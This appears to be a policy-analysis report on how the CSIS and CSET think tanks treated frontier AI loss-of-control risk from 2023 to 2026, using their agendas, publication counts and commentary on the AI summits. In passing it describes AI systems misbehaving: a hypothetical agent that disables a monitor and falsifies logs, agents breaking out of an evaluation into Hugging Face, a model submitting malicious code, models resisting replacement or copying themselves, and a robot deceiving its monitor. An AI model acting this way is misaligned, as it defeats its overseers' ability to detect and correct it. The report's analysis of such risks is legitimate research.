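# How CSIS and CSET responded to frontier AI risk after 2023

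## CSIS, CSET and the kinds of AI risk at issue

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are research centers in Washington, D.C., that advise US policymakers on national security. CSIS is a bipartisan think tank that covers defense and foreign policy. CSET is part of Georgetown University and studies a few technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and biotechnology. Before 2023, researchers at both centers wrote about AI mostly as a matter of national power, asking which country trains the engineers, which one makes the chips, and how quickly the US military can put the technology to use.

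From 2023, CSIS and CSET also had to deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and with the risk of losing control of it. Loss of control means AI systems acting against the intent of the people responsible for them, in ways those people cannot reliably detect, stop or reverse. This risk fits poorly into a national security institute's usual work because it can arise without an enemy or rival. Researchers at the two centers could treat it as a subject of its own or mention it in passing while discussing hostile users of AI and competition with China.

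### The two centers in early 2023

CSET is the older of the two AI programs. Georgetown announced it on February 28, 2019, the same day its main funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), published Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). The foundation gave $55 million over five years. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* introduced the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. His team included William Hannas, formerly a leading analyst of Chinese science at the CIA, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing to study Chinese AI.

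Open Philanthropy funded CSET out of concern about the risks of advanced AI, which had little to do with beating China. It filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* its staff complained that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority. They argued that superiority does not make a country safe, because it neither reduces accidents nor addresses "emergent effects", harms such as arms races that arise from a whole system rather than any single part. Pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make both much worse. The staff also listed among the grant's risks that CSET might draw regulators to AI too early. CSET therefore started with a sponsor whose concerns were close to loss of control, and with a team well suited to studying China.

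The team's China expertise shaped much of the early research. In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Toner, by then CSET's interim executive director, recalled that the center began in 2019 by studying the talent, data and semiconductors that go into AI progress. Its semiconductor researchers concentrated on the machines that make chips, some of which come from a single supplier. They reasoned that an export control, a legal limit on foreign sales, works only where the buyer cannot find the same goods elsewhere. Toner still considers controls on those machines sound but thinks officials have enforced them poorly. CSET also keeps large datasets and an in-house translation team, and one project drew on almost 3,000 tenders from the Chinese military.

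By August 2021 CSET reported more than 50 full-time staff, more than 120 reports and total funding of over $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Its staff remark in *Must Read Research*, a guide for newcomers, that a reader could spend days on semiconductors, China or technical talent alone. CSET did less work on safety, but it published a series of primers, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, that explained to policymakers why machine learning systems fail.

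The CSIS program was younger and had less money. CSIS announced the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies on April 3, 2023, with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee (CSIS, 2023). Its first director, Gregory C. Allen, had joined CSIS a year earlier to run an AI governance project. Before that, he directed strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he worked to speed up the military's adoption of AI (CSIS, 2022).

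The 2023 announcement described "a new phase of global competition" led by the United States and China. Allen spoke of "robust protections" as well as adoption, but the announcement did not mention AI systems that fail or escape their operators' control. A press release is weak evidence of what researchers will later write, but the themes lasted. In early 2026, the web page of CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center described research on the balance of power between nations, export controls, and faster AI adoption by the military and intelligence agencies.

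### Events from 2022 to 2026

Six developments set much of the agenda for both centers.

- November 30, 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought large language models to the general public.
- October 30, 2023: President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among much else, required developers of the largest models to report to the government.
- November 1–2, 2023: The United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with 28 countries, China among them, and the European Union.
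- January 20, 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close in ability to the best American ones. By March, Semafor's *China catching up to US on chip science, report finds* described DeepSeek's abilities as adding urgency to the race for advanced chips.
- July 2026: AI agents, systems that take a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction, broke out of an OpenAI security evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the evaluator METR reported in August. In a British government test the same month, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

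Governments at Bletchley treated AI as a shared danger, while DeepSeek's success revived talk of a race. The July break-ins involved AI systems doing things their developers had not asked for. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) already listed intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as separate risks.

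### Misuse, accident, competition and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person or state uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a terrorist might ask a chatbot how to make a pathogen more contagious, and the danger grows as the chatbot gets better at answering. Because the system does what its user wants, the remedies are to deter malicious users or keep them from getting the capability.

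In an accident, nobody intends the harm, and the system behaves in a way its makers did not want. In the CSET policy brief *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagine a fleet of driverless taxis that brake when they detect a human face near the windshield. When city buses begin to carry a concert poster showing Bruce Springsteen's face, the taxis stop short beside every bus, causing thousands of collisions. The brief divides such failures into three groups. The taxis show a failure of robustness, in which unfamiliar input makes the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer meant. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

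Competition can raise the danger even when everyone is careful and well-meaning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this a structural risk and illustrate it with the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected her in time for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Changing one person's conduct would not have removed that pressure. The problem is harder between states because no higher authority sets common rules for them. Zwetsloot, then a research fellow at Georgetown, published this argument with Allan Dafoe less than three weeks before CSET opened.

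Competition risk is the danger that the race to lead in AI will undermine safety. It differs from competition framing, the habit of treating an AI question chiefly as one of who leads, usually the United States or China. Writers who adopt this framing mostly want to win the race and may see safety rules as an obstacle. The framing and concern about the risk can appear in the same document.

Loss of control differs from an ordinary accident in what people can still notice and undo. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to make its software run faster. The agent finds that a monitoring program slows everything down, so it disables the monitor and edits the log to hide the change, though no user asked it to. The engineers go on trusting the altered log, whereas the taxi company in Arnold and Toner's story learns of the fault at the first collision and can take its cars off the road.

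Researchers define loss of control differently. The strictest definition, from the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, requires systems to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes that definition, along with an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets around a single guardrail already counts. This report uses a definition between the strictest and the loosest, which requires conduct against human intent that people cannot reliably detect, stop or reverse, but not a catastrophe.

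*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI because they trust it or because rivals are doing the same. The passive kind overlaps with competition, so a passage about racing with China can bear directly on loss of control if it explains how the race leads people to hand over decisions.

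Researchers also disagree on whether loss of control is a category of its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives "rogue AIs" a heading alongside malicious use, AI races and organizational risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places loss of control under malfunctions, next to everyday reliability problems, but gives it a separate subsection. A CSET or CSIS analyst who classifies it as an accident risk is therefore taking a similar approach, and what matters is whether the analyst discusses it separately there. Lawmakers had begun to address it specifically by November 2025, when Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) listed a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the texts in which it appears.

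### Four questions to ask of a document

A risk has standing at a research center when its researchers name it separately, explain it, make recommendations for it and come back to it later. The opposite is absorption, in which they mention the risk only inside an argument about misuse, competition or the adoption of AI. Four questions tell the two apart:

1. Do the authors name loss of control apart from misuse?
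2. Do they explain how it could happen?
3. Do they recommend anything aimed mainly at it?
4. Did the center return to it?

The phrase "loss of control" was in general use after the Bletchley summit, and a paper could easily mention the risk without explaining it. Explaining it requires describing how a working system could become one that its operators cannot correct, for instance through a badly chosen goal or training that rewards a model for looking obedient.

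The question about recommendations needs a stricter test, because many proposals help with several risks at once. If a proposal would lose most of its point in a world where every AI user was honest, it is aimed at misuse. That describes limits on who may use a model that can design toxins, but not tests of whether a model behaves differently when there are no signs that it is being monitored. A paper can explain the problem well without recommending anything to address it. In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published after Bletchley, Michael Frank names "rogue AI" and describes how systems might develop goals at odds with their instructions, but makes no recommendation about it.

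Judging whether a center returned to the subject requires looking at its whole output. CSET has published far more than the Wadhwani Center, so a raw count of mentions would overstate its relative attention to the subject. A missing explanation of a mechanism also counts for less in a short commentary, which has little room for one, than in a long report.

The four questions measure attention, not usefulness. A government database of AI incidents, which Arnold and Toner proposed in 2021, could help officials catch an early loss of control even if nobody designed it to do so. But a proposal that helps by chance is easy to drop or redesign when its intended purpose falls out of favor.

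One sentence in *AI Accidents* shows how to apply the questions. Near the end of their discussion of assurance, Arnold and Toner write, "An AI system might even actively resist being controlled". They add that designers might build in this resistance, or that the system might learn it as a strategy during training. The sentence doesn't name the kind of risk it describes, but it is clearly not misuse, which Arnold and Toner set aside at the start of the brief.

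The paper's explanation falls short. It tells a story about an airliner whose autopilot dampens the pilots' sudden movements of the control wheel, so that they cannot pull out of a bad turn. The autopilot is working as its designers intended, so the story does not illustrate a strategy learned in training. A few pages earlier, the paper mentions a better example, a robot that learned to trick its human monitor into believing it had succeeded at its task, but uses it to illustrate badly specified goals and never connects it to resistance.

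The brief ends with four recommendations: share information about accidents, fund safety research, develop standards and testing, and cooperate across borders. All four address AI accidents in general, and none is mainly about systems that resist control, though the proposed research would include work on assurance, which might well help. The brief's list of conditions that make accidents more likely, which runs from competitive pressure to distracted users, doesn't mention such resistance either. The other papers in CSET's *Key Concepts* series cover adversarial examples, interpretability, specification and the measurement of uncertainty, and none is presented as being about resistance to control. Before 2023, then, CSET had named the possibility but written little about it.

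## What agendas, appointments and publication lists show

Both centers got new directors in the autumn of 2025 and used the change to set out what they planned to study. Neither made loss of control a separate line of research. CSET came closer, because its new director put the frontier of AI among the center's priorities. CSIS mentioned frontier models mainly as a field in which the United States has to compete.

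### New leaders at CSIS

CSIS (2025) named Aalok Mehta director of the Wadhwani AI Center on November 4, 2025. Mehta had worked at two frontier AI developers. At Google he led policy on responsible AI, including testing and evaluation, and at OpenAI he oversaw domestic policy when it released ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. He had also worked on technology policy at the White House and the Federal Communications Commission, and his doctorate was on AI competition between the United States and China.

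Under Mehta, CSIS wanted the center to study how the United States can compete "across the full AI stack", from data centers through frontier models to applications. It also promised work on jobs and AI literacy, and on governing AI responsibly "amid intensifying global competition". CSIS did not mention any danger that comes from the models themselves. Tests for models that resist oversight could still fit under responsible governance, and Mehta's time at Google would have prepared him to lead such work.

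The center's standing statement of aims also does not specify which risks AI governance should address, though it puts national and multilateral governance first, ahead of the work on export controls and military adoption. CSIS as a whole is blunter and frames AI as a competition. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, which gathers AI work from all its programs, it writes that "the race for AI dominance will determine who shapes the global order".

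Gregory C. Allen, the center's first director, stayed on for some months as host of the institute's AI Policy Podcast and was still recording episodes in late March 2026. He later announced in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* that he was leaving CSIS, and introduced Mehta as the new host. On October 13, CSIS (2026) announced a new vice president, Chris Fall, for the Economic Security and Technology Department, which houses the center. Fall arrived too recently to have had much effect on its published work.

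### New leaders and research lines at CSET

Helen Toner, part of CSET's founding team, became interim executive director on September 2, 2025, succeeding Dewey Murdick, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). CSET still called her interim when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026. She has since become Executive Director, according to CSET's *Our Team*.

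In an interview that CSET published about the appointment, Toner said the center would keep studying the use of AI for national security, the workforce, and competition with China, and would "be ready to study" new challenges at the frontier as they emerged. She also said that CSET has no house view and that its researchers may disagree on contentious issues. A CSET paper that takes loss of control seriously therefore doesn't commit the center to that position, and colleagues who haven't written about the risk may still take it seriously.

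Toner was more definite about the frontier a few months later. In the annual report for 2025, CSET (2026) published a letter in which she described a strategic review and the four priorities that came out of it:

- the American and Chinese technology sectors
- responsible adoption of AI for national security
- Project ATLAS, a tool for finding trends in scientific research
- "the security and governance implications of progress at the frontier of AI", on which CSET would expand its work

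Murdick's letter in CSET's 2023 annual report listed "AI harms" alongside immigration, export controls and outbound investment. Toner's wording gives frontier AI more prominence, though it is broad enough to cover hackers and Chinese rivals as well as systems that escape control. She also highlighted a closed-door workshop on automating AI research, a topic she called central among AI insiders but "largely absent from policy conversations".

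CSET's structure does not yet reflect the new priority. When it advertised for a *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* in September 2026, its website listed ten research areas: Applications, Assessment, Biotech, Compete, CyberAI, Data, Peer Watch, Regions, Supply Chains and Workforce. None is devoted to frontier AI, though Assessment comes closest. CSET's *Research Areas* introduces it by calling AI systems "failure-prone, unreliable, and opaque", and its researchers work on standards, testing, auditing and certification. This work continues the concern with accidents that Arnold and Toner wrote about in 2021. The advertised post also covers "issues of judgment and control" between people and machines. In a military setting, that could include officers trusting a system too much, which is close to passive loss of control.

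CSET's plans for 2026 are more telling. In *Our Research*, the Governance team promised work on state AI laws and on how good governance can make democracies more competitive. The CyberAI team planned to study distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the limits of AI agents. No team mentioned losing control of AI, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, comes up only under Peer Watch, the team that studies foreign countries' technology strategies. That section says China is pursuing it "aggressively" and describes the danger as the United States losing its lead.

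Cara LaPointe, who joined as Director of Analysis in the fall of 2025, may be the person best placed to change those plans. The new research lead will report to her. She spent more than two decades in the US Navy, where her work included robotics and autonomous systems, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*.

### Counting titles

Publication lists give a rough measure of where the two centers put their effort. The table below covers 63 titles from seven lists on their websites. Two of the lists are on the Wadhwani AI Center's page and three are on CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The other two are CSET's *Reports* list and the list of recent publications and blog posts on its *CyberAI* page.

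A title counts as military if its main subject is drones, Ukraine, war or the armed forces. The military column goes by subject because keywords can be misleading. For example, "Avoiding Catastrophe", a November 2025 commentary on CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence*, is about privacy in disaster management. A title counts as naming AI safety if it uses the word "safety" about AI. The table leaves out CSET entries that have a summary but no title.

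| List | Period | Items | Military | Names AI safety | Names loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, reports | June–July 2024 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CSIS, Wadhwani AI Center | May–July 2025 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| CSIS, all programs | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| CSIS, all programs | Nov.–Dec. 2025 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| CSIS, all programs | Dec. 2025–Jan. 2026 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| CSIS, Wadhwani AI Center | March–April 2026 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
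| CSET, CyberAI | July–Sept. 2026 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Military titles make up 12 of the 36 CSIS titles from 2025 and 6 of the 14 from 2026. The apparent rise comes from the mix of lists, since most of the 2026 titles come from the Wadhwani AI Center, and six in ten titles on the center's own page are military in both years. The 2026 count excludes the podcast episode "Anthropic Goes to Court While Claude Goes to War in Iran" because its title is as much about a lawsuit as about a war.

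Even six in ten overstates the military share, because CSIS lists an event, its transcript and its podcast version separately. Counting each subject once, three of seven in 2025 and four of eight in 2026 are military. One researcher, Kateryna Bondar, wrote or recorded five of the center's twelve military items, most of them about drones. The pattern may therefore reflect one analyst's productivity as much as a decision by the center's leaders.

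All four CSIS items with AI safety in their titles are episodes of a weekly news podcast hosted by Allen, who has since left. The episodes cover the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute, safety concerns about an Anthropic model, California's SB 53 and a New York bill. None of the reports, briefs or commentaries on the five lists has AI safety in its title.

CSET's titles are spread more evenly across topics. The seven from 2024 include work on AI governance, Huawei's chips and Chinese military AI. The six from 2026 include Andrew Lohn's report *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, which argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic or military benefit. The title closest to the subject of loss of control is "Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?", a July 2026 blog post by Colin Shea-Blymyer.

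### What the titles miss

Titles show how a center divides its time among subjects, but they reveal little about what its researchers say. The title *AI Accidents*, for example, does not indicate that Arnold and Toner discuss systems that resist control. Short lists also miss some publications. The titles counted for summer 2024 do not include another paper in CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* series, on measuring uncertainty, which was published that June. The count also omits "Lost in Definition", a January 2026 CSIS brief on how confusion about AI agents hampers governance, and everything CSIS did after the July break-ins, including an event in August.

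Some of the centers' most relevant work does not appear in reports. In early 2026 the CSIS podcast hosted Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, who helped write the second *International AI Safety Report*, which covers loss of control. Both centers also brief officials in private. CSET's *Who We Are* lists among its initiatives a grants program for technical research on the long-term security implications of AI. Toner led the program before she became director.

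CSET's page *Helen Toner* lists twelve entries from February to August 2026, nearly all of them interviews, press comments and op-eds. Three concern what AI systems might do against people's wishes: a television segment that touched on systems resisting, an interview about models' harmful behavior, and an op-ed about the attack on Hugging Face. A count of CSET reports would include none of these. But an op-ed doesn't commit a research team to further work, so these entries are better evidence of the director's concerns than of the center's program.

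### Other security think tanks

Several security institutes have written about loss of control rather than leaving it to computer scientists, which makes its absence from the titles more significant. In July 2025 the research organization RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report on how governments should prepare for emergencies in which people lose control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that works on technology and national security, wrote about warning signs. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades the severity of incidents, with Level 5 meaning a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms" that corrective measures cannot repair. IST's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as models departing from their authorized limits so far that a human operator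 can no longer prevent or constrain the results.

The closest comparison is the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan Washington think tank that also works on China, chips and military AI. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* describes a standing project with five lines of work. The first covers dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, "risks of future misalignment or loss of control from agentic AI systems", and the systemic risks of competition with China. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. CNAS lists loss of control separately from misuse and competition, which neither CSIS nor CSET does in its statement of aims. But it gives the risk only half a sentence, and another line of work is meant to preserve the US advantage in computing hardware.

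In the fall of 2026 CNAS went much further with *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*, by Ben Hayum with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers. Sovereign agents operate outside human control and "pursue open-ended, evolving survival", according to the report as quoted in *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes 2026), a post on a personal blog. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarized the argument as a warning about agents that never stop, as opposed to agents that go rogue during a task. *Sovereign Agents* predicts that such agents will be possible soon if they are not already. Readers may doubt that forecast, but with this report CNAS made loss of control a subject in its own right.

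A count of main titles would have missed even this report, because only its subtitle names the risk. CNAS was also still writing about competition. Earlier in 2026, its *Reports* listed a paper on distillation by Hayum and Daniel Remler that opens with the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions in AI. Funding doesn't clearly separate the centers either, since Coefficient Giving, CSET's founding funder, also pays for the CNAS project.

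## Commentary on the AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and researchers at both centers commented on them. Governments at the first summit signed a text that lists both misuse and loss of control as risks, which gives a standard for judging the commentary. The hosts of the next three gave safety less and less attention. CSIS writers mostly described this change, though one came close to objecting to it. A CSET researcher who attended the Paris summit said he was disappointed.

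### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government focused the AI Safety Summit on two risks, misuse and loss of control, according to its *AI Safety Summit introduction*.

The Bletchley Declaration, published on the UK government's website, mentions problems of control twice, each time alongside misuse. It attributes both partly to the fact that nobody fully understands what the most capable models can do. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and encourages developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control". It does not describe how people might lose control of a system.

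Participants went further in the first day's roundtables, including one on loss of control chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information. According to the roundtable summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in that session thought current systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed when asked to plan toward a goal, and could do little in the real world. They expected future models to improve on all three. They could not rule out that future systems would threaten humanity's existence, and they thought a pause in some parts of frontier development might be suitable.

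The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also recorded ideas for later meetings. Some participants suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it, or that governments should test models early in training. Another idea was an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France. None of the CSIS commentaries on Bletchley, Seoul and Paris mentions them.

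### CSIS's debrief on Bletchley

Michael Frank, then a senior fellow at the Wadhwani Center, wrote a two-part debrief. The first part, published by CSIS, follows the first four roundtables in order, but Frank renamed some of them. He changed "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI" to "'Rogue AI' and Superalignment". Superalignment is OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Frank also added "primarily among non-state actors" to the heading on misuse.

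Frank calls rogue AI a theoretical risk and the subject of an ongoing debate, but he explains why some researchers worry about it. He cites a July 2023 post in which Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI admitted that they had no way to steer a superintelligent system and warned that training on human feedback would probably stop working once models outpaced people. He adds that they hoped to have technical solutions by 2027.

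He then closes the subject by quoting Teo's roundtable, where delegates viewed the systems of 2023 as "relatively easily controlled" and said that they "do not present an existential risk". He leaves out the possible pause and the participants' warning that the reasons for this reassurance might not hold for future models. By July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, those reasons largely no longer applied.

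Frank also writes that delegates resolved to define decisions "that should not be handed to an AI system". Participants had made that point about overreliance, the passive kind of loss of control. Frank does not make this connection, so the idea reads like a general precaution.

On misuse, Frank noticed that delegates discussed cyberattacks only by non-state groups, whereas many people in Washington worry about Chinese espionage and the theft of AI companies' secrets. He expected the summit's friendliness to break down over this issue. He thought agreement on biological weapons should be easier, reasoning that every country present had joined the treaty that bans them. Israel, however, attended but has never joined the treaty.

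Frank gives more space to the summit's critics than to loss of control. They argued that attention to frontier models was drawing policymakers away from bias, discrimination and automated decisions that already hurt people. Vice President Kamala Harris made the case more diplomatically at the US embassy, asking whether a faulty algorithm that costs an elderly man his health coverage is not "existential for him". Most of the civil society groups in London met at the British Library because the organizers had not invited them to Bletchley Park. Frank does not say which side is right, but he says policymakers seem to underestimate how skeptical these groups are.

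In CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, Frank turns to institutions, including the new British and American safety institutes. He lists five principles in the Declaration, such as regulation that balances risks with benefits and safety testing by developers. He includes loss of control under "safety risks of shared concern". The rest of the piece covers what might make AI safe in practice and doesn't mention loss of control.

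He imagines a technical solution in which safety is built so deeply into a model that no amount of adversarial prompting could produce unsafe output, much as a phone opens only for the right fingerprint. This treats the user as the source of danger, but a model that refused every harmful request could still pursue a goal its developers never chose.

Frank reports that many regulators in both countries thought existing legislation already gave them enough power. Gill Whitehead of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said that the Online Safety Act covered many uses of AI, including deepfakes and search. Such powers apply to products people use, so none of these regulators is clearly responsible for a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers before release.

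Frank is more hopeful about markets. Earlier chatbots produced racist and misogynist text, which made them useless as products, and he suggests that ChatGPT won its lead partly by being safer. But customers can punish only misconduct that someone has detected, such as a chatbot's insults. Competition can also make companies less careful, as it did when Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake on their test car. Frank's example for norms, public anger at UnitedHealth's use of algorithms to end patients' coverage, also depends on exposure.

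Frank foresaw how the series might change. He pointed out that Britain had been free to set an agenda that suited its national goals, and that South Korea and France would soon have the same freedom. He also noted that France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and wanted to support its domestic industry.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain cohosted a smaller summit on May 21–22, 2024, and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, by Gregory C. Allen and research associate Georgia Adamson, covered it in a question-and-answer format.

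Allen and Adamson wrote that the criticism that the broader agenda was a dilution "has some merit". They gave a diplomatic reason, which was that other international forums already covered the wider questions about AI and a narrow focus on safety had made the British summit unusual. They did not discuss what governments might overlook if they spent less time on frontier risks, and their piece mentions neither misuse nor loss of control.

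Allen and Adamson judged the Seoul summit a success chiefly because more countries were setting up safety institutes and had agreed to link them in a network. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* also counted the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made there as a major outcome. Allen and Adamson do not list these commitments, although developers' promises about their own models are at least as relevant to loss of control as new government safety institutes.

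French officials had told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics at the Paris summit, and Allen and Adamson thought the organizers might reduce it to part of a discussion on governance. They were right, but they did not say whether the change would be a mistake.

### Paris, February 2025

France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited more than 1,000 people. The main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access to AI, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in investment. Vice President JD Vance told the audience he had not come to talk about AI safety. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

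In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli, a senior fellow at the Wadhwani AI Center, described about 100 side events, some on the new risks of frontier AI, especially "loss of human control". In the year since Bletchley, she wrote, the capabilities of frontier models had grown enormously, "and so have the risks and the need for guardrails". The leaders had preferred to talk about speeding up progress.

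This was the closest CSIS writers came to objecting to the change. The sentence on guardrails appears in a paragraph about the disappointment of civil society groups, so Caroli may partly have been reporting their view, but she states it as fact. She also wrote that safety seemed to have disappeared from the summit's official documents and faded from the leaders' speeches. She found that many of the companies that had made commitments in Seoul had kept them, but none presented its safety framework in Paris, and they showed off new products instead.

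Caroli did not explain how people could lose control of AI or recommend bringing the subject back. She reported that some European officials wanted to end the summits and work through existing international bodies.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, also went to Paris. He said in an *Expert Q&A* interview with The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that industry and opportunity had dominated the main event while the risks were "sort of pushed off to the side". He had attended several of the side events on risk, and he was "sort of disappointed" that governments were not discussing how to have safety and innovation together.

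He supported this with the example of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Developers first used it to stop chatbots from explaining how to build bombs, and later to make models better at reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1 and DeepSeek with R1. Because a method developed for safety had also made models more capable, he doubted that safety and capability were simply opposed.

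Nagorski then asked what people were not worried enough about. Shea-Blymyer began with deepfakes, then described tests by Apollo Research and Palisade Research in which AI systems tried to resist after learning they might be replaced. He also described a Chinese report of models copying themselves onto other machines, and said, "This is a real concern, this threat of replication and loss of control." He distinguished existing evidence of misuse from the fear of systems "that we don't understand well enough to control".

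In a short interview, Shea-Blymyer distinguished loss of control from misuse and gave examples of how it might begin. His practical suggestions were more general. He wanted developers to communicate better about how they test their systems, and he was pleased that AI incident reporting had gained support in Paris.

He blamed politics as well as the race with China. He recalled that Donald Trump's first executive order on AI, in 2019, had been about both competition and safety. Six years later safety had dropped out, he said, partly because the idea had become politicized. He thought an AI disaster comparable to a plane crash might bring it back.

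Neither researcher was as blunt as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, he argued that the organizers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" discussion of risk. He wanted governments to address the dangers of advanced models through separate channels rather than try to steer the next summit back toward them. He also thought a race between the leading nations was the most direct way for the world to lose control of AI. RUSI published the piece as his personal view, but it shows that a security think tank could publish a plain objection and a proposed remedy.

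### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. It was organized around three themes, People, Planet and Progress, and its stated aim was to turn the world's attention to "demonstrable impact", according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the series had begun with the existential risks of frontier AI and had come to center on real-world effects. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) described the same turn toward adoption and development, and noted that the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration after rejecting the one in Paris.

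CSIS took part in the preparations for the India AI Impact Summit. In December 2025, Allen interviewed S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's technology ministry (*Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, 2025). CSIS announced that the event would address both the opportunities and the risks of AI. On January 30, 2026, CSIS held an official pre-summit conference, whose program included the French and Indian ambassadors, a panel on AI governance and another on innovation in India (*Exploring Global AI Policy Priorities Ahead of the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

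In The AI Policy Podcast's *The Indian and French Ambassadors to the US on Global AI Summits* (2026), Allen opened by calling the summit "a big, exciting opportunity". He asked Laurent Bili, the French ambassador, where the Paris summit had succeeded and where it had fallen short. Bili answered that the first goal was to change the global narrative and "not to be too defensive about safety". Allen moved on to the Indian program without following up on this. Vinay Kwatra, the Indian ambassador, had already said that the discussion should focus more on outcomes than on regulation.

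As host, Allen had reasons to be polite to an ambassador, and he was enthusiastic about the summits as events, which he thought could shape the global conversation on AI. But he had written in 2024 that adding other topics risked diluting the series, and his guest was one of the people responsible for that change.

CSIS's web page *India's AI Impact Summit* collects ten events and writings from the months before the meeting, on subjects such as electricity grids, disaster management and AI in the Global South. None of their titles mentions frontier risk. The page's contact works for the India chair, a program on India's economy, which helps explain the emphasis. The notes for *Live from New Delhi*, a podcast episode with Allen and McCullough recorded on the summit's last day, list segments on India's goals, the investments and the main speeches, but none on safety.

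CSIS discussed the summit again at its development conference in April. The webcast announcement, *Outcomes from the India AI Summit* (2026), describes a shift "beyond questions of safety and governance" toward implementation. "Beyond" suggests that governments had finished with those questions, though CSIS may have meant only that the topic had changed. The announcement expresses no regret about this shift, and the concerns it raises are about coordination and about developing countries being left behind.

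### How much weight quick commentary can bear

CSIS's response was descriptive after Bletchley and Seoul, critical in places after Paris, and welcoming before New Delhi. These responses came from different people doing different jobs. The comparison with CSET is based on one interview about Paris.

Commentary written soon after a summit follows the host's agenda. A one-page explainer on Seoul would be expected to cover innovation and inclusivity, so Allen and Adamson's omission of loss of control is weak evidence of what they thought about it. Choices that the event left to the writer are better evidence. Frank chose where to stop quoting the roundtable, Caroli chose to ask whether safety had disappeared, and Shea-Blymyer chose to go beyond deepfakes in answering Nagorski's open question.

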